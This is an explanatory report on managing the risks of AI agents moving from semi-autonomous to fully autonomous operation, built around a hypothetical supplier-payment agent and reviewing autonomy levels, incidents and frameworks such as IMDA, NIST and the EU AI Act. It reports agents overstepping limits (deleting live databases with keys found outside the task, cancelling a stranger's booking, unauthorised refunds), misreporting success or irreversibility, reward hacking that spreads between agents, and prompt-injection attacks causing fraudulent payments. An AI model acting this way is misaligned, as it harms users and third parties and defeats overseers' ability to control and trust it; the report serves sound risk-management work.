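# Risk management for AI agents moving from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operation

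## What does it mean for an AI agent to become fully autonomous?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent can look up a record, fill in a form, send an email or make a payment, then check the result and go on to the next step. An agent is semi-autonomous if a person must approve some of its actions before they take effect. It becomes fully autonomous when no action needs prior human approval. This change has the largest consequences when an agent runs an end-to-end workflow, meaning a complete business process from the triggering event to the final effect.

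Paying suppliers is a workflow of this kind. A hypothetical company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging 2,000 euros each, for a monthly total of about 20 million euros. The workflow starts when an invoice arrives and ends when the money leaves the bank. In between, someone has to read the invoice, match it to an order and a delivery, query any discrepancies, enter it in the accounts and schedule the payment. The company gives this work to an agent and makes the manager of its payments team the agent's supervisor.

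### The parts of an agent

AI agents have no agreed definition, but most have similar parts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists eight in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The model, usually a large language model, interprets inputs and produces the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits, for example that it must match every invoice to an order. Memory holds information from earlier work, such as the fact that one supplier bills freight separately. Planning is the model's ability to produce a series of steps for a task. Tools are functions the model can call to interact with other systems, such as searching the orders, writing to the accounts or submitting a payment. Protocols are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with one another.

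The last two parts, controls and logs, are for safety. Controls include access limits, automatic checks on the agent's behaviour (which IMDA calls guardrails) and requirements for human approval. Logs record what the agent did, so that people can monitor it and later reconstruct how a mistake happened.

Tools make an AI model riskier because they let it act on its mistakes. A model that misreads an invoice only produces a wrong number, but with a payment tool it can also make a wrong payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly.

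### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is the extent to which it decides what to do without human instruction or approval. Companies can easily confuse the two, which leads them to choose the wrong control.

Either can grow without the other. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody supervising it. It has a great deal of autonomy and can do almost nothing. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback. (Their word for what the tools make possible is "agency", which is close to action-space.)

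The invoice agent's action-space and autonomy can grow independently. If the company connects the agent to the bank but still has the manager approve every transfer, only its action-space grows. If the agent can only read invoices and save draft entries, and the manager stops reviewing how it plans its work, its autonomy grows, but the worst it can do is still to save bad drafts.

According to IMDA, an agent's action-space widens as the agent moves from an isolated test environment to the company's internal systems and then to outside services, and from reading data to changing it. It widens a great deal when the agent can operate a computer and browser as a person would, because the agent then no longer depends on specifically defined tools. Autonomy rises when the agent is told to use judgement instead of following a detailed procedure, and when people are less involved in the work. IMDA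 says most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a permission system in which an agent may be allowed to take part in an action but still face a limit on how independently the action can go ahead. The system's top level covers agents that delegate bounded authority to other agents, which scales built around one user and one agent tend to leave out.

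### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for almost fifty years. The usual starting point is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restate the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the lowest level, a person does everything without help from a computer, and at the next, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) connects this scale to the later SAE levels of driving automation, a standard for cars that showed how such a scale can support both regulation and industry practice.

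Feng and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and name each level after the role left to the user.

At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request or makes suggestions that need the user's approval. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over its work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may not be able to take over the work directly.

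At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent contacts them only when it cannot continue alone because it has failed, lacks a password, or has reached an action that needs a signature. At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

For the invoice agent, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent does | What the supervisor does |
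|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Reads the invoice on her screen and suggests a matching order | Checks the match, enters the invoice and pays it herself |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the day's invoices and prepares the routine ones for payment | Edits the plan, keeps the disputed invoices, takes over where she likes and approves payments |
| 3. Consultant | Runs the whole batch and asks how to treat unclear cases, such as a partial delivery | Answers questions, asks for changes and approves the payment list |
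| 4. Approver | Pays invoices that match; waits for approval of large payments, new suppliers and changed bank details | Approves or rejects those cases |
| 5. Observer | Pays all valid invoices and settles mismatches with suppliers by itself | Reads the logs, audits a sample afterwards and can halt the agent |

Organisations have a reason to move towards the bottom of the table because doing so reduces the time spent on checks. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking 10,000 invoices a month takes 500 hours, or the full working time of about three people. If the agent at level 4 refers one invoice in fifty, the supervisor needs ten hours. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

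Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. The same model with the same tools could work at any of the five levels, and a more capable agent does not have to be more autonomous. This seems right, though capability still limits which levels are sensible.

A single level for the whole agent may also be too coarse. Parasuraman and colleagues asked which functions of a system to automate and to what extent, and the same question applies to AI agents. The company could let the agent read and match invoices at level 5 while keeping payments at level 4.

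### Why "fully autonomous" does not mean unwatched

A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens. The point in the workflow where the agent waits for approval is a checkpoint. A human is on the loop when a person watches and can intervene, but the agent does not wait. Moving from level 4 to level 5 takes the last person out of the loop, but the company can still keep someone on the loop.

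Published definitions disagree about how much supervision remains under full autonomy. In Feng and colleagues' definition, humans still have logs and an off-switch. IMDA's most hands-off arrangement allows for audits after the fact. Liu and colleagues' risk rubric puts "human-on-the-loop" in the middle and reserves the top grade for agents with no real-time oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares such scales, including one whose highest level requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control. It reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is plausible by that standard, but an agent that pays invoices overnight with no checkpoint already qualifies if full autonomy only means acting without prior approval.

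The label "fully autonomous" is a poor guide to risk on its own. For an agent that pays suppliers, it matters more whether someone is watching overnight, whether that person can stop the agent while it is running, and whether anyone audits the payments later. Someone who can stop the agent partway through a batch can prevent further wrong payments, while an auditor who finds them a week later can only ask suppliers to return the money.

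The five levels also do not capture every arrangement well. Suppose the agent queues its payments for the evening and the supervisor can remove any of them before the bank executes the run. This is hardly level 4, because no payment needs her approval, but she has finer control than the off-switch of level 5. Many companies might reasonably prefer this arrangement to either level. Some researchers, including Mitchell and colleagues (cited by Liu and colleagues), argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which would rule out level 5.

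### How far the move has gone

Products for this kind of work are already on the market. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including 13 platforms for automating business workflows. To be included, an agent had to be capable of at least level 2.

Whether an agent can finish a job unattended is a separate question. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 240 freelance projects, most of them real commissions from online platforms, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work, which human evaluators compare with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, based on whether a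 reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The AI company Anthropic released two new models in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3%.

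Better models account for only part of the rise, because for the mid-2026 tests the Center for AI Safety also gave agents stronger supporting software, including a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. The index excludes projects that require interaction with people, though real clients and suppliers tend to demand it. Humans also still have to do the grading. An automated judge that the Center tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.25%.

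AutomationBench, a test from the workflow software company Zapier, is closer to accounts work than freelance design is. It places an agent in a simulated company, gives it one request and no chance to ask questions, and grades only the records and messages that exist when the agent stops. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported a best score of 9.9% in April. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the best score on finance tasks is now 65%. The difference is only a rough measure of progress, because the finance figure covers one domain and comes from a later version of the test.

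Shepard and Salimans made the tasks hard on purpose, with outdated entries and near-identical names, so a 65% score does not mean that an invoice agent would get a third of its invoices wrong. Even a small model scored 97% on a set of simple tasks. Their findings about the failures are more worrying for a supervisor who relies on the agent's own reports, because in April the three leading models reported success on 72% to 91% of the tasks they failed.

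Tests on an employer's own work give less favourable results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Risk, and who answers for it

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its impact. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, averaging 2,000 euros each, and pays one in a thousand wrongly. That is ten wrong payments a month, worth 20,000 euros. If an automatic check catches eight of them, the other two are worth 4,000 euros. The risk left after controls is called residual risk, and somebody in the company has to decide whether to accept it.

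Multiplying likelihood by impact can hide the difference between frequent small losses and a rare large one. Ten small errors a month that together cost 20,000 euros have the same average monthly cost as a fraud that costs one million euros once in fifty months. A company could absorb the small errors for years and still be ruined by the fraud, which is a reason to record likelihood and impact separately as well as their product.

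The supervisor's approval at level 4 is a control. Removing it increases the residual risk unless another control catches the errors she would have caught. If she was approving everything without reading it, removing her approval may add almost no risk, but only because it was providing little protection.

Responsibility means doing the task, accountability means answering for it, and liability means being legally required to pay for the harm, though people tend to blur these terms in everyday speech. As the invoice agent moves up the levels of autonomy, it takes over more of the responsibility, but people remain accountable, as IMDA insists.

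Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice. The payments manager, or whoever decided to let it pay without approval, has to explain the loss to the finance director. The law determines whether the deployer (the company using the agent) or the developer that built the agent or its model has to pay for the loss, which may well not fall on whoever has to explain it.

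## Which risks grow when an agent runs a whole workflow?

When the company lets its agent pay suppliers without approval, it loses several safeguards that the supervisor provides. She checks the numbers and reads instructions the way the company meant them. She has her own bank login, so a thief has to get past both her and the agent. She works slowly enough that a fault in the morning's batch can do only limited damage by lunch, and her name is on every payment she approves. Without her approval step, ordinary mistakes get through more often, and some kinds of failure become possible that were hardly possible before.

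In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued in May 2026, the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners) sort the risks of agents into five categories. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

| Category | Source of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker borrows its identity | The agent can change suppliers' bank details when it only needs to read them |
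| Design and configuration | Poor set-up, such as unvetted add-ons or permissions that the system checks only once | The agent can still use a payment permission that the company withdrew last month |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to clear a backlog, the agent marks missing goods as delivered |
| Structure | Faults travel between connected agents and tools | A payment agent accepts a total that a matching agent misread |
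| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct what caused an action | Three agents each hold part of the log of a wrong payment |

Most real incidents fall under several of these categories, so the categories are more useful as a checklist of risks than as a way to classify incidents.

### How a minor tool can take over a trusted agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with an imaginary organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and, through it, gains the agent's permissions. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments without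 setting off an alert. Every action runs under the agent's identity, so the logs look normal and the organisation is slow to notice.

Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few rights makes a trusted program with many rights act for them. In the invoice company, the weak tool might be a currency converter. Nobody would guard it closely, because it cannot pay anyone. But the agent, which can make payments, reads whatever the converter returns, and that can include instructions as well as exchange rates.

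People who handle steps in a payment workflow can limit what an attacker gains by taking over an agent. A clerk would ignore an exchange rate that came with an order to pay a stranger, and a supervisor who approves payments under her own login has access rights that the attacker doesn't get from the agent. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. This helps less as the task grows, because an agent that handles everything from the arriving invoice to the bank transfer needs a lot of access.

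Attackers can also put instructions into the material an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns in which hidden instructions on malicious websites led agents to make unauthorised payments. An invoice agent is an obvious target because every invoice it reads comes from outside the company.

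### Small tasks with access to everything

Bad permissions can cause harm without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for running car-rental companies. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, but one of its commands deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

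The account comes from the founder, Jer Crane. After the agent ran into a problem with a login credential, it searched files outside its task, found a digital key for the cloud host Railway and used it to delete the wrong storage volume, according to Botcrawl. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the key worked across environments, Railway's interface let one command erase a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on that same volume.

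Accounts of the recovery differ. TechSpot describes PocketOS rebuilding what it could by hand, while ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds the deletion took. A person on the loop can limit harm that builds up over hours, but a single destructive command requires a control that acts before it runs.

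In a similar case that drew wide attention in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, even though he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then told him that the deletion could not be rolled back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. An agent's own judgment about what can be undone is therefore a poor guide to what to do next.

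In *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue*, Nanda asks whether the agent that reads supplier documents can also update the supplier master, the company's central file on its suppliers. If it can, and the file holds bank details, one forged letter announcing a new account could redirect every later payment to that supplier.

### Reaching the goal in a way nobody wanted

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an Australian, "Andrew", had asked the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked if he could move to the top. The agent had discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent as writing that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position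 #1". Andrew moved up to third. According to Information Age, he told the agent to put back the customer it had removed, but it could not.

Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it to find out. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective but defeats the intention behind it. In a simpler example from the five agencies' guidance, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart.

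The gym story depends largely on Andrew's own account, and sceptical readers pointed out that he works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers will usually refuse to do such things. Still, the case illustrates the judgment human workers bring to a job without instructions, since few receptionists would need a written rule against removing a stranger from the list.

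In a business, such a failure can go unnoticed for longer. A CNBC report summarised in Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* describes a customer-service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to win positive reviews. An agent told to minimise overdue invoices might similarly pay the disputed ones. As Future Humanism points out, nothing crashes in such cases, so the usual technical alarms don't go off.

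Asking an agent whether it understands the rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) tested nine models in 328 simulated situations. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when they read a short description of a risky action, but no model behaved safely in more than 26% of the same situations when it had to act. The models are now old, and the test was harsh because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Adding a separate checker, built on the same model, raised GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9% to 72%.

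### How small errors add up

Structural risk comes from the connections between steps, tools and agents. In the simplest case, small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose that paying an invoice takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.5% of the time. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, so about 950 of the 10,000 invoices each month would have at least one error. To reduce that to 100, the agent would have to cut its error rate at each step by a factor of ten, from 0.5% to 0.05%.

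Many of these errors, such as a wrong department code, are a nuisance but would not lead to a wrong payment. However, a wrong digit in an account number can mean losing the whole amount.

The calculation assumes that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. In practice, errors cluster, because a blurred scan or an unusual contract causes trouble at several steps. If the error rate per step stays the same, clustering reduces the number of spoiled invoices, although an invoice with several errors may be harder to repair. At the extreme, the same 50 invoices go wrong at every step. If no invoice ever has more than one error, 1,000 invoices go wrong, so 950 is close to the highest possible count.

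Self-correction also lowers the figure. If the agent or a separate check finds and repairs four out of five errors, the effective failure rate of each step falls to 0.1%, and about 200 invoices a month still contain an error. But some corrections cause new errors. If the bank executes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries without checking may pay twice.

A check also does little good if it accepts a faulty input as true. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case that led Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper subscription company, to suspend its AI agent in 2026. The company had emailed a customer that their next order would cost $69.50 for 24 rolls, when it meant 48. The customer questioned the increase, and the agent confirmed it. The company can correct a wrong price with another email, but an invoice agent that accepted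 a typing error in the same way might already have sent the money.

Errors can cluster across invoices as well as within them. If invoices go wrong independently, the agent will nearly always get between 850 and 1,050 wrong each month. If it instead made no errors for nine months and then, after a software update, got 9,500 invoices wrong in the tenth, the monthly average would be the same, but an auditor who sampled payments during the first nine months would have found no errors.

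One agent that handles every invoice can repeat the same misunderstanding thousands of times, and a second agent built on the same model may share it. A team of clerks spreads this risk because different people misunderstand different things. In the CNBC report's manufacturing example, an AI system at a drinks company did not recognise the new holiday labels and produced far too many cans.

### How shortcuts spread between agents

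Companies can also divide a workflow between several agents that read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one agent cheats. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent might write code that returned the answer needed to pass the test without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

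Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their code, where an automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

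Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission, and that the record also shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

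Cheating spread through larger groups too. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. This smaller difference is a reason to start the invoice agent afresh for each batch.

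The results vary widely between models. Fourteen of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents in an accounts department would cheat.

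How the cheating spread matters more to a company than the exact rates. Suppose a matching agent gets an invoice through without a delivery note by typing "delivery confirmed", and the accounting system accepts it. Every agent that reads the payment history can now copy a shortcut that the system accepted, even if each agent passed its tests when working alone. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. Deleting rejected shortcuts from the shared history also seems sensible, but Vaid did not test it.

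Google DeepMind researchers saw cheating spread among 100 agents working on mathematics, with fake solutions sweeping through the remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from incidents at AI developers and elsewhere that individually safe agents often do not make a safe group.

### When nobody can explain what happened

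A manager can ask a clerk why she paid an invoice, but an agent's decision is harder to explain afterwards. The five agencies warn that agents may hand tasks to other agents in ways their operators cannot see, and that the same prompt can lead to different actions. Even complete logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find what matters.

The difficulty grows when the workflow involves more than one company. In a hypothetical example from Fortune (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set.

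### What developers worry about

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM about the risks they see. Inaccuracy came up most often (19 of 35), followed by actions that people cannot explain or trace (16) and leaks of confidential or personal information (14). Ten developers worried about attacks on or damage to the systems their agent connects to, eight about agents breaking their own policies, and seven about compounding errors. One developer's IT agent had already drawn the security team's attention by trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains all the other files on a system. The counts show how many developers at one company raised each risk, so they do not measure how often things go wrong.

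The developers mostly prioritized risks that threatened their product's success. Safeguards had to compete with other work. Of the 35 developers, 22 said safeguards increased engineering costs, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. Many safeguards also made the agent less useful. One developer, for example, replaced an agent's free planning with a predefined workflow.

Responsibility for the risks was also often unclear. Fifteen developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. They also disagreed about who is at fault when an agent makes a mistake. One saw the agent as a tool and would blame the office worker who used it, while another objected to firing an employee for something the agent had done. A company that buys an invoice agent therefore cannot assume that the agent's developer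 has dealt with every risk, especially risks that cost the buyer money without hurting the agent's sales.

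## What do existing frameworks and laws require, and where do they stop?

A company that cannot count on its agent's developer to handle every risk needs its own rules. It can draw on a good deal of advice that standards bodies, cyber agencies and governments have published since 2023, and much of the advice from 2026 is about agents. Most of this advice is voluntary. The binding rules apply to particular uses of AI, which probably do not include paying suppliers.

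### General frameworks for managing AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework is voluntary and has four functions. Governing means setting policies and assigning roles. Mapping means describing what the system is for and whom it could affect. Measuring means testing the system and tracking its risks, and managing means deciding which risks to reduce and reducing them. For the invoice agent, the company might appoint an owner, list the ways a payment could go wrong, track how often each one happens and decide which to tackle first.

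ISO/IEC 42001, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in December 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to keep its use of AI under control. This standard is voluntary too, but a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not guarantee that a particular agent behaves well.

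Both documents are older than most of the agents now in business use. Akto, a company that sells security tools for agents, argues that NIST's framework predates the common use of agents that call tools, and that it treats risk mostly as a property of a model's output, such as bias or unreliability. Akto profits from the gap it describes, but the dates support its claim. NIST does ask organisations to have a way to deactivate a system that strays from its intended use. But the framework leaves a company that runs an agent overnight to decide how long a permission lasts, whether the agent may hand part of its task to another agent, and what happens to a half-finished batch of payments when someone halts the agent.

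Long-running work also makes it harder to judge actions one at a time. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) points out that each step an agent takes can look harmless even when the whole sequence is unacceptable. Suppose the invoice agent changes a supplier's contact address, confirms new bank details with that address and then pays an invoice. It may have permission for all three steps, but together they look like a common payment fraud.

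### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's IMDA published the first version of its framework for agents in January 2026 and a revised version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It has four dimensions:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation chooses suitable uses and limits the agent's tools and access before deployment.
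- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It allocates duties inside and outside the organisation and checks that human oversight still works over time.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** It tests the agent, introduces it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells employees what the agent can do and trains them to work with it.

In version 1.5, IMDA expanded the last dimension to cover employees who lose their skills because an agent does the work. If nobody on the payments team remembers how to match an invoice to a delivery, the team cannot take over when someone halts the agent.

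IMDA staff also helped to organise the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a meeting held in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed to the resulting consensus, which includes ten principles for managing agents:

1. **Least privilege:** the agent's permissions follow its current task instead of staying fixed from deployment.
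2. **Traceable identity:** each agent has a verifiable identity, so that others can tell which agent acted and on whose behalf.
3. **Auditability:** logs record what the agent did, and any tampering with them shows.
4. **Validated deployment:** the organisation tests the agent and releases it in phases.
5. **Adversarial resilience:** the agent withstands deliberate attacks, including attacks through its tools.
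6. **Multi-agent stability:** errors do not spread or build up between connected agents.
7. **Runtime assurance:** monitors check that the running agent stays within its authorised behaviour.
8. **Interruptibility:** people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and the agent cannot interfere with the means of doing so.
9. **Legibility:** people can understand why the agent acted as it did.
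10. **Human oversight:** people make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky and reversible an action is.

The participants described their findings as exploratory, and some of the principles are more mature than others. Least privilege comes from decades of security engineering and has broad support, while keeping groups of agents stable is still a research problem. The principles cover agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused, but not agents that work as built and effectively pursue the wrong goal. They also do not cover how to retire an agent, such as an old invoice agent that still holds a working bank credential.

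*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, is also voluntary. It is written for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, with separate advice for those who design, develop, deploy and operate agents. The guidance advises organisations to fit agents into their existing cyber security instead of creating a new discipline. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. For example, an invoice company might find that half its discrepancies come from one confusing order form, which it could simplify.

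The Australian Government has issued stricter rules for its own agencies in an addendum to its technical standard for AI. Agencies "must" make a human accountable for each agent's behaviour, keep a human in the loop or on the loop, and be able to explain how the system reaches decisions. They "should" coordinate agents through a software layer and set rules for what the agents may store in memory. IMDA allows people to oversee an agent only by auditing its work afterwards, but the Australian rules do not.

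The addendum suggests that agencies document decisions by prompting the model to think step by step and recording the result. This suggestion is weak because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what led to its answer, so an agency that relied on it could end up with a convincing but false explanation. A record of the data the agent read and the tools it called is better evidence.

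### What NIST has published on agents

NIST opened a separate programme for agents, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, in early 2026. Its three pillars are industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the initiative began with a request for information on securing agents, a set of listening sessions, and a concept paper on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. Pillsbury adds that NIST's frameworks often influence purchasing requirements and financial supervisors even though they are not binding.

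By early December, the programme had produced useful parts but no complete framework. On identity, NIST has followed the concept paper with a series of blog posts, the second of which is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", so the term in these documents does not imply anything beyond current systems.)

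The most practical of the new documents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

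These agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's policies or controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through hidden instructions. If the invoice agent decides by itself to skip the delivery check and pays for missing goods, that is a control incident, and the company has to fix the agent's behaviour. If the agent skips the check because of instructions hidden in a forged invoice, the loss may be the same, but it is a security attack, and the company has to find out how the attacker's text reached the agent and whether other invoices contain it.

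Security specialists still see a general risk management framework for agents as work to be done. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible AI security projects. Developing such a framework came tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell testing or monitoring of AI systems and could gain from the framework.

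### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, whatever its level of autonomy. The high-risk purposes it lists include recruiting and managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable.

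Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to over-trust an automated system), override or reverse its output, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

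These articles do not require a person to confirm each result, except under a special rule for identifying people by their faces or other biometric data. It therefore seems that a high-risk agent could run without checkpoints if someone on the loop had enough information and time to intervene. The Act does not specify how much information or time is enough.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A transparency duty already applies, under which people who deal directly with an AI system must be able to know that it is one, unless this is obvious. An invoice agent that emails a supplier's clerk about a missing delivery note would come under this rule.

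Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so the stricter duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because the same software can do many jobs. If the payments manager asks it to rank her clerks by performance, she is using it for a listed purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties as well, and in principle a single request could be enough to do this.

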